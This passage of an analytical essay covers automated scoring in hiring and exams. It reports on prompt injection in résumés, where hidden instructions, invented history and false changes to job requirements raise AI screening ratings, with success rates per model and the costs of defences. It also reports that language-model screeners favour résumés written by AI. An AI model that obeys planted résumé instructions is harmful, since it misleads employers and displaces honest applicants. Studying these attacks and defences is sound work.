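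The gain shrank as more applicants added the sentence, and with DeepSeek it was close to zero once about 80% of the equally good applicants had added it. To see why, suppose ten equally good applicants compete for three interviews, and the model always ranks those who praise themselves above those who don't, in random order within each group.

| Applicants who praise themselves | Their average rank | Places gained | Their chance of an interview | Chance for the others |
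|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 100% | 22% |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 60% | 0% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 1 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0 | 30% | – |

If every applicant adds self-praise, none of them gains an advantage, but the practice won't necessarily die out, because each applicant still has a reason to add it. The "places gained" column, like the measure Baxi and colleagues use, compares each applicant's result with what it would be if nobody praised themselves. A real applicant has to take the others' behaviour as given. If nine applicants already praise themselves, the tenth has no chance of an interview without the sentence and a 30% chance with it. In this example, adding the sentence improves an applicant's expected rank by 4.5 places, however many others have added it. More than half of the job seekers in Greenhouse's survey who hadn't used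 hidden text said they were considering it.

If the hireEZ figure is about right, most real applicant pools are still near the top of the table, where few people use the trick and those who do have the most to gain. Real pools are also larger and more varied than the experiment's ten résumés, which were built from one template, and both models in the experiment are now old.

### How far hidden text raises a rating

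In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (December 2025), Mu, Liu and colleagues tested more elaborate additions. They matched real LinkedIn profiles with real job advertisements and drew 150 pairs at random. Each model rated the candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if the rating rose by at least one level.

The researchers tried four kinds of text in four places in the profile. The table gives average success rates for some of the models.

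| Model | Instruction | Invented job history | Keywords | False change to the job requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 28.9% | 13.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 40.0% | 6.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 16.6% | 9.1% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 95.9% |

For most models, false changes to the requirements worked best, such as a note claiming that the post was now open to beginners. The reasoning setting made a very large difference to GPT-5 mini. The rates in the bottom row are oddly similar, with every kind of text working almost every time. The model may have rated the original profiles unusually harshly, which would leave nearly all of them room to rise.

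Keywords were the weakest method on most models, although skills are what real applicants hide most often. The experiment may underrate keywords because Mu and colleagues left in the code that hid them, so the model received them with labels such as "HIDDEN_SKILLS". White text extracted from a PDF has no such label and looks like an honest list. Many real systems also match keywords before any language model is involved.

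### What the defences cost

Mu and colleagues tried two defences. They added a line to the prompt telling the model to reject anyone trying to cheat. They also inserted an unrelated instruction into each of 10,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned a model to point out the inserted text without obeying it.

| Defence | Keyword attacks that succeed | Requirement attacks that succeed | Honest candidates rated a match |
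|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Prompt | 7.9% | 80.7% | 33.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 12.3% | 54.6% | 35.9% |
| Both | 6.6% | 41.1% | 26.8% |

Together, the two defences would reject far more honest applicants than applicants who use hidden text. Among 1,000 applicants, ten would have hidden text at roughly the hireEZ rate. Averaged over all four kinds of text, the defences cut the success rate by 26.3 percentage points, which would stop about three of the ten. Roughly 190 honest applicants would also lose their match. Some of them may have deserved rejection, but the defences weren't designed to check for that.

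*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) tested milder defences on newer models. The researchers wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing specific qualifications. To test security, they placed instructions in résumés and compared several ways of presenting the text to four language models. These included adding a warning that the résumé was evidence and not a source of instructions, enclosing it between markers, and replacing every space with a symbol to mark the whole text as the candidate's.

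Roy and colleagues report in their introduction that separating the résumé from the instructions cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but their detailed results vary by model. Without protection, three of the four models often complied. A warning alone was enough for GPT-OSS-120B, and the warning and symbols together greatly reduced compliance in MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying even with both. An employer would therefore have to test the defence on the model it uses.

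In Barach's experiment, markers around the résumé stopped all 72 attacks, while filters without markers let 16.7% through. But Barach used a simulated screener programmed to obey instructions outside the markers and ignore those inside. The perfect score follows from that rule, as Barach largely acknowledges, and a real model may not follow such a rule, as the Nemotron results show.

Barach's more useful recommendation is to extract only the text that appears on the page. This removes hidden skills as well as hidden instructions, without requiring the software to infer the applicant's intent. An applicant could still put the text in plain view, but then a recruiter might notice it. The method would not remove visible self-praise or visible lies, such as a false claim of ten years' experience with Python.

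Roy and colleagues also compared the models' stated reasons with the résumés. The attempts to interfere included text in résumés and unauthorised requests from inside the company. In all 93 cases where an attempt reversed the decision, the justification contained a new error, such as a missing qualification marked as present or a reason that contradicted the decision. This happened in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision held. Checking the reasons against the résumé could therefore expose some successful attacks.

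### The applicants an employer never sees again

An exam board that doubts an essay's score can have people mark the essay again. But rereading a résumé only gives an employer another opinion about how the applicant would perform, because the résumé just describes work done elsewhere.

Opinions about whether a candidate matches a job vary a lot. Mu and colleagues asked three people with experience of hiring in software to judge 61 pairs of candidates and jobs. All three agreed on only 25 pairs, an agreement of 0.167 after correcting for chance. Models also disagreed when given the same 463 pairs with no hidden text. A DeepSeek model accepted 80.3% of candidates, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 19.9%. An employer that used only one of these models would have no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

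Job performance data would be better evidence, but employers have it for very few applicants. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a large American company. For each opening, the company received about 200 applications, rejected about 190 based on the résumé, interviewed about ten people and hired about one. The researchers had performance ratings for only a small group of those hired.

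Suppose hidden text lifts two weak applicants into the ten interviews. The interviewers turn them down, which attracts no attention because they turn down nine out of ten applicants they interview. The two applicants who were displaced receive a standard rejection and find work elsewhere. One of them might have been the best hire of the year, but the company's records will never show it, so an outside auditor working from those records can't discover it either.

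Economists call this the selective labels problem. Outcomes exist only for the people whom an earlier decision let through. The problem also affects any model trained on those outcomes, and the direction of the error is hard to predict. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a hypothetical manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only the women who interviewed badly. His records would make women look like poor workers. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) gives the example of a manager who demands more of African American applicants than of white ones. The African Americans he hires are unusually strong, so a model trained on their performance would rate African American applicants too highly.

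Li, Raymond and Bergman used three partial remedies. They checked whether a model's scores predicted hiring among the people the company had interviewed. They estimated how rejected applicants would have done from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. The company also assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were stricter than others, so they could examine people who got an interview only because their screener was lenient. Using similar résumés, they estimated that the company would have hired 32% of the applicants a conventional model chose, compared with 10% of those its recruiters chose.

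Their main proposal is a model that deliberately selects some applicants it is unsure about, so that the company learns how they do. Its estimated hiring rate was 27%, slightly below the conventional model's. It would produce some of the missing evidence, but mostly about whom the company wants to hire, which may differ from who would do the job well.

Hidden text especially undermines the estimate from similar résumés, which assumes that two applicants with the same recorded skills have the same prospects. An applicant who can't program in Python but hides the word in white text has the same recorded skill as one who can.

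## When candidates and their writing change

A scoring model can start giving wrong scores even if nobody hides text, memorises a template or changes the model. It would still give last year's essays the same scores. But this year's essays may come from different people, answer different questions or be written with more help from software, so the patterns the model learned from the old essays may no longer hold.

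### A new mix of candidates

Suppose an engine scores one group of candidates correctly on average but a second group half a point too high. (On the GRE, e-rater once scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did.) The average error is only 0.05 points if the second group makes up 10% of candidates, but 0.20 if it grows to 40%. With a standard deviation of one point, the larger error exceeds the customary limit of 0.15, although the engine scores each essay exactly as before. The second group's scores were already too high when the engine was approved, but averaging across all candidates made the error too small to fail the approval test.

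A new mix of candidates can also lower QWK even when the engine makes no more errors than before. In the earlier example, a person and a model agreed on 80 of 100 essays and differed by one point on the rest, which gave a QWK of 0.80. Suppose they agree just as often, but the candidates are more alike, so that the person and the model each give 10 essays a 0, 80 a 1 and 10 a 2. QWK then falls to 0.50, because chance alone would produce much more agreement.

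Differences between cohorts are hard to interpret. In the Cambridge-led study of psychology essays, the language models' QWK with examiners was 0.61 at one university and 0.33 at another. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) states in its full title that agreement is "specific to model, prompt and institution". Some of that variation may come from the spread of marks or from the examiners.

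Agreement between model and human scores doesn't always change with the cohort. *Exposía* (2026) compares GPT-5.2's scores with human scores for research proposals by two successive groups of students. Overall agreement was 0.82 for the first group and 0.83 for the second, even though the groups differed in language, topics, graders and assessment procedure. Agreement on one criterion, Feed Forward, differed noticeably. The result is reassuring about a prompted model over one year, but it is weak evidence about a model trained on one cohort's essays. It also doesn't test the effect of ChatGPT's arrival, because both groups started their course long after it appeared.

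### New questions

A new question changes the words and arguments that a good answer contains. A count of grammatical errors should still mean roughly the same thing, but a list of expected keywords may become useless. A fine-tuned language model may have learned either kind of pattern.

The usual experiment trains a model on the essays for all questions except one, tests it on the essays for that question, and repeats this for each question. *ICLE++* (2026) points out a flaw in running this experiment on ASAP, a standard collection of essays. Some ASAP questions ask for a story, some for an argument and some for a response to a text, and the rubrics differ. A model tested on stories has therefore learned partly from arguments. If agreement falls, the cause could be the new question, the new type of writing or the new rubric. *ICLE++* offers a collection of only persuasive essays, which removes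 most of this confusion.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports that models trained on one set of French essays did even better on a separate set, where they equalled or beat human raters on every measure. However, the reference scores in the second set came from a large pool of raters, so they contained less random error.

This could account for much of the improvement. Suppose a model's scores have a correlation of 0.90 with the scores that essays truly deserve. If the reference is a single rater with a reliability of 0.70, we measure a correlation of 0.90 × √0.70 = 0.75. If it is a large pool of raters with a reliability of 0.95, we measure 0.90 × √0.95 = 0.88. Even if the model's true correlation fell to 0.80 on the new essays, we would measure 0.78 with the large pool and conclude that the model had improved slightly. The French models may well have carried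 over perfectly, but testing this would require comparing both sets against equally reliable references.

### When fluent prose stops predicting good reasoning

AI writing tools cause a different problem, because they change the meaning of the features that a model relies on.

A hypothetical exam rewards only reasoning, with 5 points for strong reasoning and 3 for weak. The scoring model can detect only whether the prose is fluent. In the first year, half of the 100 candidates write fluently, and most of those also reason well. The model learns to give fluent essays 4.6 and rough ones 3.4, which is the correct average for each group. By the second year, 40 of the 50 rough writers have an AI tool that polishes their prose but doesn't change their reasoning.

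| Essays | Strong reasoning | Weak reasoning | Average score deserved | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, fluent | 40 | 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Year 1, rough | 10 | 40 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Year 2, fluent | 48 | 42 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Year 2, rough | 2 | 8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The candidates reason no better than before, but the model's average score rises from 4.0 to 4.5, and the correlation between its scores and the deserved ones falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Retraining on the second year's essays would correct the average, since the model would learn to give fluent essays 4.1. But fluency now carries little information about reasoning, so retraining would not restore the correlation unless the model measured something else.

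In this example, the rubric hasn't changed and any particular essay deserves the same score in both years, but the relation between the correct score and the one feature the model uses has changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe the same effect in a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. Customers with no recorded listening usually cancel. If a software fault records zero for people who are still listening, a recorded zero stops predicting cancellation, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

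Leest and colleagues also show why this is difficult to diagnose from the data alone. They tried a standard method that estimates a model's current accuracy by assuming that the customers have changed. When customers had changed, its average error was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the cause was a simulated fault, the error was 0.16, which was worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that accuracy had stayed the same. An exam board that sees fluency rise has a similar problem, because its candidates may have become better writers or may have better tools, and each explanation calls for a different response.

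### E-rater and essays by ten language models

ETS researchers Zhong, Hao and colleagues measured the effect on e-rater in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (2024). They had each of ten language models write 100 essays on each of two GRE questions, 2,000 in all. The instructions were the original questions plus a request for about 500 words. Professional GRE raters, who didn't know that any of the essays came from AI, scored them from 0 to 6, and so did e-rater.

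E-rater's average was higher for all ten models. The table gives the percentage of essays at each score for four of them.

| Essays by | Scored by | 0–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | People | 0 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 54.5 | 6.5 | 4.67 |
| GPT-4o | E-rater | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.5 | 31.5 | 5.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 | People | 0 | 0 | 29.0 | 64.5 | 6.5 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 | E-rater | 0 | 0 | 0 | 92.5 | 7.5 | 5.08 |
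| Llama 3 8B | People | 0 | 0.5 | 82.5 | 16.5 | 0.5 | 4.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | E-rater | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 93.0 | 1.5 | 4.96 |
| Llama 13B (2023) | People | 78.0 | 20.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Llama 13B (2023) | E-rater | 7.0 | 14.5 | 44.0 | 33.5 | 1.0 | 4.04 |

For the other six models, the gap between the averages was 0.48 to 0.69 points. People gave 78% of the oldest Llama model's essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or higher. Subtracting a fixed amount from every AI-written essay's score wouldn't solve the problem, because the size of the error depends on which model wrote the essay. E-rater also scored GPT-4o's essays higher than Gemini's, while the human raters did the reverse.

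Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, explains that e-rater's weights were learned from human essays, in which good grammar and organisation usually accompany good reasoning. AI essays get the same credit for grammar and organisation without necessarily being well reasoned. The 2024 data only partly support Hao's further claim that AI essays "consistently outperformed" human ones on language features. Compared with 200 human essays from 2021, the AI essays had fewer errors of usage and mechanics. But essays from eight of the ten models had more style problems, such as repetition, and essays from nine developed each part of the argument at less length than the human essays did.

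The experiment doesn't show that GRE candidates were gaining half a point this way, because the GRE is supervised and a person also scored every essay. The score table covers only AI-written essays, so it doesn't show how far e-rater and these raters would have differed on human ones. The essays were also unedited, and revision might change the result. Hao considers the problem most relevant to unsupervised writing and says the findings do not suggest that e-rater is "flawed". It scored the essays as ETS had trained it to, but a teacher who relied on it to mark homework would still get inflated scores for AI-written work.

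The research has since appeared in a journal as *AI‐Generated Essays*, but all ten language models are now old. The best evidence on newer writing comes from other scorers.

### AI-written essays in real applications

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications, each with five essays, to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. A commercial detector flagged virtually no essays as AI-written before ChatGPT. In 2025 it flagged 56% of applicants as having submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the programme had banned this. The rate was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones.

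Isley and colleagues in effect built a scoring model. They had a language model grade each essay on seven qualities, then chose the weights that best predicted the ratings of five admissions officers. The combined score correlated with the officers' ratings at 0.70. After ChatGPT arrived, grammar, style and clarity improved sharply. Substance, which included answering the question and showing leadership, improved much less. The invented exam above shows the same pattern, except that here substance improved a little too.

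Unlike e-rater, this model showed no clear bias towards AI writing. The officers rated essays lower when they suspected AI, but after accounting for those suspicions and the model's score, whether AI had actually written an essay made no detectable difference to their ratings. A likely reason is that the researchers set the model's weights using a sample in which about half of the essays were AI-written, whereas e-rater was trained only on human essays. If so, newer training data can remove much of the score inflation, at least when the model measures some aspects of substance.

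The officers' suspicions are also a problem because their ratings served as the human reference. Of the essays they judged more likely to be AI than human, the detector classed about a third as human. A model trained on such ratings could learn to mark down honest applicants whose prose resembles a chatbot's. A gap between human and machine scores may therefore reflect a change in how the human scorers rate essays as well as machine error.

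Prompted language models may have the opposite bias. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models screening résumés favoured those they had written over those written by people, even after the analysis controlled for content quality. The preference was stronger in larger models. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites similar findings for essays, including evidence that GPT-4 scored text higher when its wording was more predictable. Switching from e-rater to a language model could therefore replace a bias towards polish with a bias towards prose like the model's own.

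Students who use AI only for suggestions may cause a milder version of the same problem. According to *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026), comparative studies have found more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences in AI-assisted writing, and these improvements can hide weaknesses in the writing as a whole.

### Whether detectors keep working

A programme that bans AI could screen for it before scoring. Zhong and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of the ten language models, using seven of e-rater's measurements. The detectors distinguished AI essays from human ones with 95% to 99.5% accuracy. As with BABEL, e-rater's existing measurements were enough to recognise these essays. But each detector was trained and tested on essays from the same language model, and Hao warns that detectors will need continual updates as new models appear.

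Researchers have tested how detectors perform over a longer period in software that teaches mathematics. Some pupils game this software by asking for hints in quick succession until it gives them the answer, or by entering 1, 2, 3 and so on until one number is right. In *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, Levin, Baker and colleagues (2022) trained four kinds of detector on 18,737 short records of pupils' actions from 2005 and tested them on 594 from 2021.

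They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random case of gaming above a random case of honest work. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector | Trained and tested on 2005 | Trained and tested on 2021 | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
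| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The simple decision tree still performed well, while the random forest did no better than chance. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, ranked gaming below honest work two times out of three. The random forest and XGBoost had done best on the 2005 data, so anyone choosing a detector by those results would have picked one of them.

Only 31 of the 2021 records showed gaming, so the decision tree's true AUC could plausibly be from about 0.61 to 0.82. XGBoost's performance fell too far for the small sample to explain. Levin and colleagues suspect that the meaning of the inputs had changed. XGBoost relied heavily on whether the software recognised a wrong answer as a common mistake, and the list of common mistakes had changed over the years. The company had also changed the rules for hints. Pupils' habits may have changed too, but the data can't separate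 these causes.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that predict pupils' next answers. They trained the models on data from one school year between 2019 and 2024 and tested them on later years. AUC fell by roughly 0.03 for a simple model with about 2,000 parameters and by about 0.17 for one with 12.4 million. Complex models don't always degrade faster, but in both studies a model's high score on fresh data was a poor guide to how well it would perform later.

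Regular retraining would help, but people have to label new examples of gaming by hand, so developers rarely retrain their models. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) suggests methods that detect unusual patterns without labels. These should take less work to update, though they may raise more false alarms at first.

### When the skill itself changes

So far, the question has been whether a score still reflects what the test is meant to measure. In *When the Target Domain Changes*, Gui (2026) asks whether the test should still measure that.

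Universities use English tests to judge whether applicants can cope with their courses. This relies on a score showing how well someone uses English without help, and on that ability indicating how well they will communicate at university. But students increasingly read with AI summaries, draft with AI feedback and translate with AI. They need to notice when a summary is wrong or a suggested revision has changed their meaning, and a timed essay without AI doesn't test this. Gui calls this growing mismatch "AI-mediated construct drift".

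The usual statistics could remain excellent. Raters could still agree with one another, and the scores could still match those of other English tests, because those tests are also based on the assumption that students work unaided. To detect the mismatch, someone would have to study what students now do at university.

Gui presents this as a hypothesis and offers no new data. It could be tested by giving the same people similar tasks with and without AI. If their ranking stayed nearly the same, the old test would still be a good guide, but if it changed a lot, universities would need other evidence. Gui proposes research on tests in which every candidate has the same AI assistant, which could explain a word or point out an unclear passage but could not write the argument. In one suggested task, candidates would have to find two errors planted in an AI summary.

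Such a test could also be unfair, because universities usually require English tests only of international applicants. These applicants would have to prove they can work with AI, while native speakers would not.

One can object that none of this is a flaw in the scoring model, which is meant to reproduce the scores that trained people would give under the rubric. If it does so, but the rubric describes a skill that matters less than it used to, the test has the wrong purpose and a better scoring model won't help. Gui largely accepts this. The paper distinguishes construct drift from unstable scores and maintains that unaided English is still worth measuring, since students need it to judge what an AI tool gives them. Its immediate recommendation is to describe the scores more narrowly, as evidence of "unaided academic English proficiency".

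The objection holds for a supervised exam that the engine scores accurately. It doesn't justify e-rater's scores for the AI-written essays, because people applying the same GRE rubric gave lower scores. An exam board can distinguish the two problems by having trained raters apply the existing rubric to a sample of new responses. If their scores differ from the engine's, the problem is in the scoring, though the raters may be partly responsible. If the scores match but no longer help universities choose students, the board needs a different test. With automated scoring, that change would be slow because a new rubric requires new human scores and a newly trained model.

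## When the scoring model itself changes

A scoring model can also start giving different scores to the same essays. Its developers may retrain it on new human scores, or on scores that it helped to produce. If it relies on another company's language model, that company may replace the language model. Even without a replacement, scores can vary from one run to the next, or depend on which of several reasonable training set-ups the developers chose.

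### Retraining on new human scores

A traditional engine doesn't change by itself. According to ETS's *How does the e-rater engine compare to human raters?*, the company stores the weights of a finished model and uses the same formula for every new essay.

Retraining replaces the model's weights. The developers collect recent essays, have people score them, fit the model again, run the approval test and start using the new model. Some weights will change because candidates now write differently, which is often the reason for retraining. Others will change by chance, because a different sample of essays never gives exactly the same weights.

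The human scorers may have changed too. Suppose they have become half a point harsher over several years without noticing. A model trained on their recent scores will learn the harsher standard, and an essay that used to receive a 4 will receive a 3.5. The approval test won't reveal this, because it compares the new model with the same scorers.

An engine that stays the same can help to catch changes in human scoring. Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014), in *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, examined whether e-rater could help ETS monitor human scoring on the GRE over time. They concluded that tracking the gap between human and e-rater scores helps to keep the meaning of the scores consistent. But retraining e-rater on recent human scores would close the gap by fitting the engine to the raters' new standard. The gap can also widen because the essays have changed, for example if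 more candidates submit AI-written prose that e-rater overrates.

A retrained engine can also be biased because its training sample was unusual. Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, deliberately introduced a bias to imitate training on a less able group of GRE candidates. The GRE used e-rater only to check the human score, and a second person scored the essay if the two scores were too far apart. The bias increased the need for extra human scoring by 5% to 8%, yet the final scores agreed better with all-human scoring than before, probably because a worse engine's scores differ from human scores more often, so more essays get a second human score. In a programme that used the engine alone, the bias would have affected candidates' scores directly.

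That was a simulation, and there is little public evidence about what happens to candidates' scores when a testing company retrains its engine. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) points out that a programme needs to check whether scores are comparable even when the second engine is an improved version of the first. Companies seldom publish such a check. One exception is ETS's comparison of the 2014 and 2016 versions of e-rater, but it used BABEL essays, which are gibberish.

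Existing announcements describe how the model changed but not how scores changed. In *PEG Changes*, Bunch, Davis and colleagues (2017) introduced new models for PEG, an engine descended from Ellis Page's original system. The new models replaced more than 300 features with a smaller set that teachers could understand, and moved all grammar into a different part of the score. The developers also constrained the models so that improving any desirable feature, such as the number of transition words, could only raise the score, up to a limit. This makes feedback more consistent for honest students, but it also guarantees a reward for unnecessary transition words until the limit is reached. Bunch and colleagues give no figures for how far pupils' scores moved. Learnosity, which sells assessment software, upgraded all the essay models in its marking and feedback product on 27 February 2026. In its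 *Feedback Aide API Release Logs*, the company gives the reason as "continued stability and improved scoring".

Texas retrained its scoring models in spring 2024 and then rescored every response, so that season's scores didn't mix model versions. But rescoring doesn't make those scores comparable with the previous year's.

### Retraining on the model's own scores

Human scores are expensive, while a live engine produces many machine scores at almost no cost, so developers may be tempted to train the next model on both.

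Suppose an engine scores three-quarters of all responses and people score the rest, chosen at random. The engine overrates one type of essay by half a point, while people score it correctly. If the developers retrain the engine on all the reported scores, the new model will overrate these essays by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 points. After three more rounds of scoring and retraining, the error will still be about 0.16 points. Training on the human scores alone would have removed it in the first round.

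Testing the new model against the reported scores would make it look better than it is, because three-quarters of those scores came from the old model and contain the same error.

The human scores may not be independent either. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people who saw a language model's answer before judging for themselves were much more likely to agree with it, even when it was wrong. If the scorers in the example saw the engine's score and moved halfway towards it, they would overrate the essays by 0.25 points, and the error after one round would be 0.44 points. Dietz and colleagues suggest adding deliberately wrong machine judgements to test whether people are still checking.

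The error in the example shrinks, however slowly, because each round includes some correct human scores. Without them, it would never shrink, and each new model could add its own errors.

Dietz and colleagues measured a related problem in web search, where language models are increasingly used to judge whether a page answers a query. They took 60 search systems from a 2024 competition and had both people and a language model rate the results. The two sets of ratings differed on which system was better in 8% of pairs. The researchers then used the same model to reorder every system's results. People thought the results had improved, but the model was no longer a reliable judge of them, and its ratings now differed from people's in 18% of pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on the model's ratings but only 0.68 to 0.72 on people's.

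An exam engine would be in a similar position if the same language model supplied its training scores and checked the result. No public experiment seems to have measured how large the effect would be in an exam engine. Texas avoided the most direct form of the problem by training its models on scores from human readers.

### Five updates to hosted language models

A programme that scores essays by prompting a hosted language model sends the provider each essay, the rubric and the model's name. Some names refer to one fixed version, but others are aliases that the provider can point at a newer version at any time. The scores may then change even though the programme's rubric, prompt and pass mark stay the same.

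Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much scores change when the scoring model changes. The study used 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, 2,377 in total. ENEM awards up to 200 points for each of five skills, for a maximum of 1,000. Twelve language models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored each essay three times, all through one Amazon platform, except that one model became unavailable before it could score the English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis methods before collecting data. The study took 110,571 requests and cost about $460.

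The twelve models included five pairs of older and newer versions. Sunkavalli compared each pair on the Portuguese essays:

| Older version → newer version | Change in average score | QWK with human scores, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
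| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

All five updates changed severity by more than chance could explain. Sunkavalli tested this by repeatedly reversing the sign of randomly chosen score differences and recording the largest average shift across the five comparisons each time. The actual shift from each update was larger than at least 99% of these recorded shifts.

Two of the updates made scoring more generous and three made it harsher. Sonnet became more generous with one update and much harsher with the next, so its history would not have helped predict the second change. Programmes that went straight from Sonnet 4 to 4.6 would have seen scores fall by 88 points.

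The largest shift, from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, would lower an exam's average score by 133 points if both models scored the same essays with the same instructions. That is about 27 points on each of the five skills, or two-thirds of the 40-point step between neighbouring marks. It is also 0.74 of a standard deviation of the human scores. If scores are roughly normally distributed with that spread, a candidate in the middle of the old results would drop to about the 23rd percentile of those results. If the pass mark is 600, an essay that used to score 700 would typically get about 567 and fail.

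In practice, next year's cohort would write new essays, so nobody would see the same essays with two sets of scores. The programme would see only a lower average, which a newspaper could easily report as a collapse in writing standards. An update like Nova's could instead hide a real decline of 125 points. If the provider changed the model halfway through marking, two candidates in the same exam could receive very different scores for equally good essays.

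The human reference in this study is weak because the ENEM scores come from commercial websites that correct practice essays, and nobody has documented who the scorers were. This matters for the QWK figures, which are low for every model, but it doesn't affect the shifts, because each shift is the difference between two versions' scores for the same essays.

A more important limitation is that Sunkavalli could reach the models only through the platform, so the shifts might come from the models or from changes in the software that runs them, such as how it groups requests or rounds numbers. The effect on an exam board's candidates is the same in either case.

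### A prediction that failed

Sunkavalli had hypothesised that an update would shift severity but change QWK with human scores by no more than 0.02. In that case, a programme that monitored only QWK would have missed the shift.

The results refuted this. QWK did not meet the test for staying the same in any of the five comparisons. It clearly changed in four, and the Llama result was inconclusive.

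This pattern makes sense because a very harsh or generous scorer gives marks further from the reference, which lowers QWK. Nova Lite scored 148 points below the human average and its successor only 23 below, so QWK rose. Sonnet 4.6 scored further from the human average than Sonnet 4.5, so QWK fell. The older Llama model was 30 points too generous and the newer one 40 points too harsh. These errors are similar in size, which probably explains why QWK hardly changed even though scores shifted by 71 points.

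So a programme that regularly compares the model with people on the same essays has some chance of noticing an update through QWK, but QWK would not show whether scores had gone up or down. Correlation with human scores would have been a worse check, because for Sonnet it rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, in the update that lowered the average score by 133 points.

### Updates to models with fixed weights

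To find out whether such shifts can come from the models themselves, researchers need models they can download and run unchanged. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three such models (Qwen, Gemma and Mistral Small). The models scored machine learning research proposals based on real conference submissions.

The newer Qwen was more lenient than the older one by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was harsher on a test set of 48 proposals, half of them picked as sound or flawed examples, but on 220 others the difference was much smaller and statistically uncertain. These results contradict a common assumption that newer models are stricter.

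The newer Mistral had a more serious fault, giving the same score to 93% of 300 proposals. Its average score had risen, so anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that it was a bit more lenient. Its scores were no longer informative, but its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the variation. The same version worked normally on a set of code reviews, so a test on one task wouldn't necessarily have found the fault.

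Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of failure, which need different responses. Suppose the old version of the model gave three essays 3, 4 and 5. If the new version gives them 2, 3 and 4, the programme can add a point to every score. If it gives them 4, 3 and 5, no adjustment to the scale will restore the old order, so the programme has to score the essays again. If it gives all three a 4, the programme shouldn't use it.

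Real updates can combine these. Qwen mainly became more lenient, but 37% of the proposals in its top 30% still changed. Some of that change would have happened without an update, because the models ran with settings that leave some randomness in the scores. Zhang and Yang also gave both versions the same facts about each proposal, in case the newer one had more information. This did little to narrow the gap between the versions.

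A programme also cannot assume that an update improves accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested how well language models choose the better of two answers. None of the nine comparisons between neighbouring releases of the MiniMax model showed a reliable gain.

### From 62% acceptable to 10%

The largest shifts appear in peer review, where experts judge research papers for a conference or journal. For *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty recent models review submissions to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference. Guo collected the reviews in November 2026, before the conference had made its decisions, so no model could have had access to them. Each model rated papers from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 favour acceptance.

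Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, favoured accepting 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers. Opus 5.5, released in September, favoured accepting 10% of the same papers. The newer version moved 95 papers from acceptance to rejection and none the other way. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and again no paper moved from rejection to acceptance. Running the same version twice on a smaller sample moved at most 5 of about 24 papers, so random variation can't account for the change.

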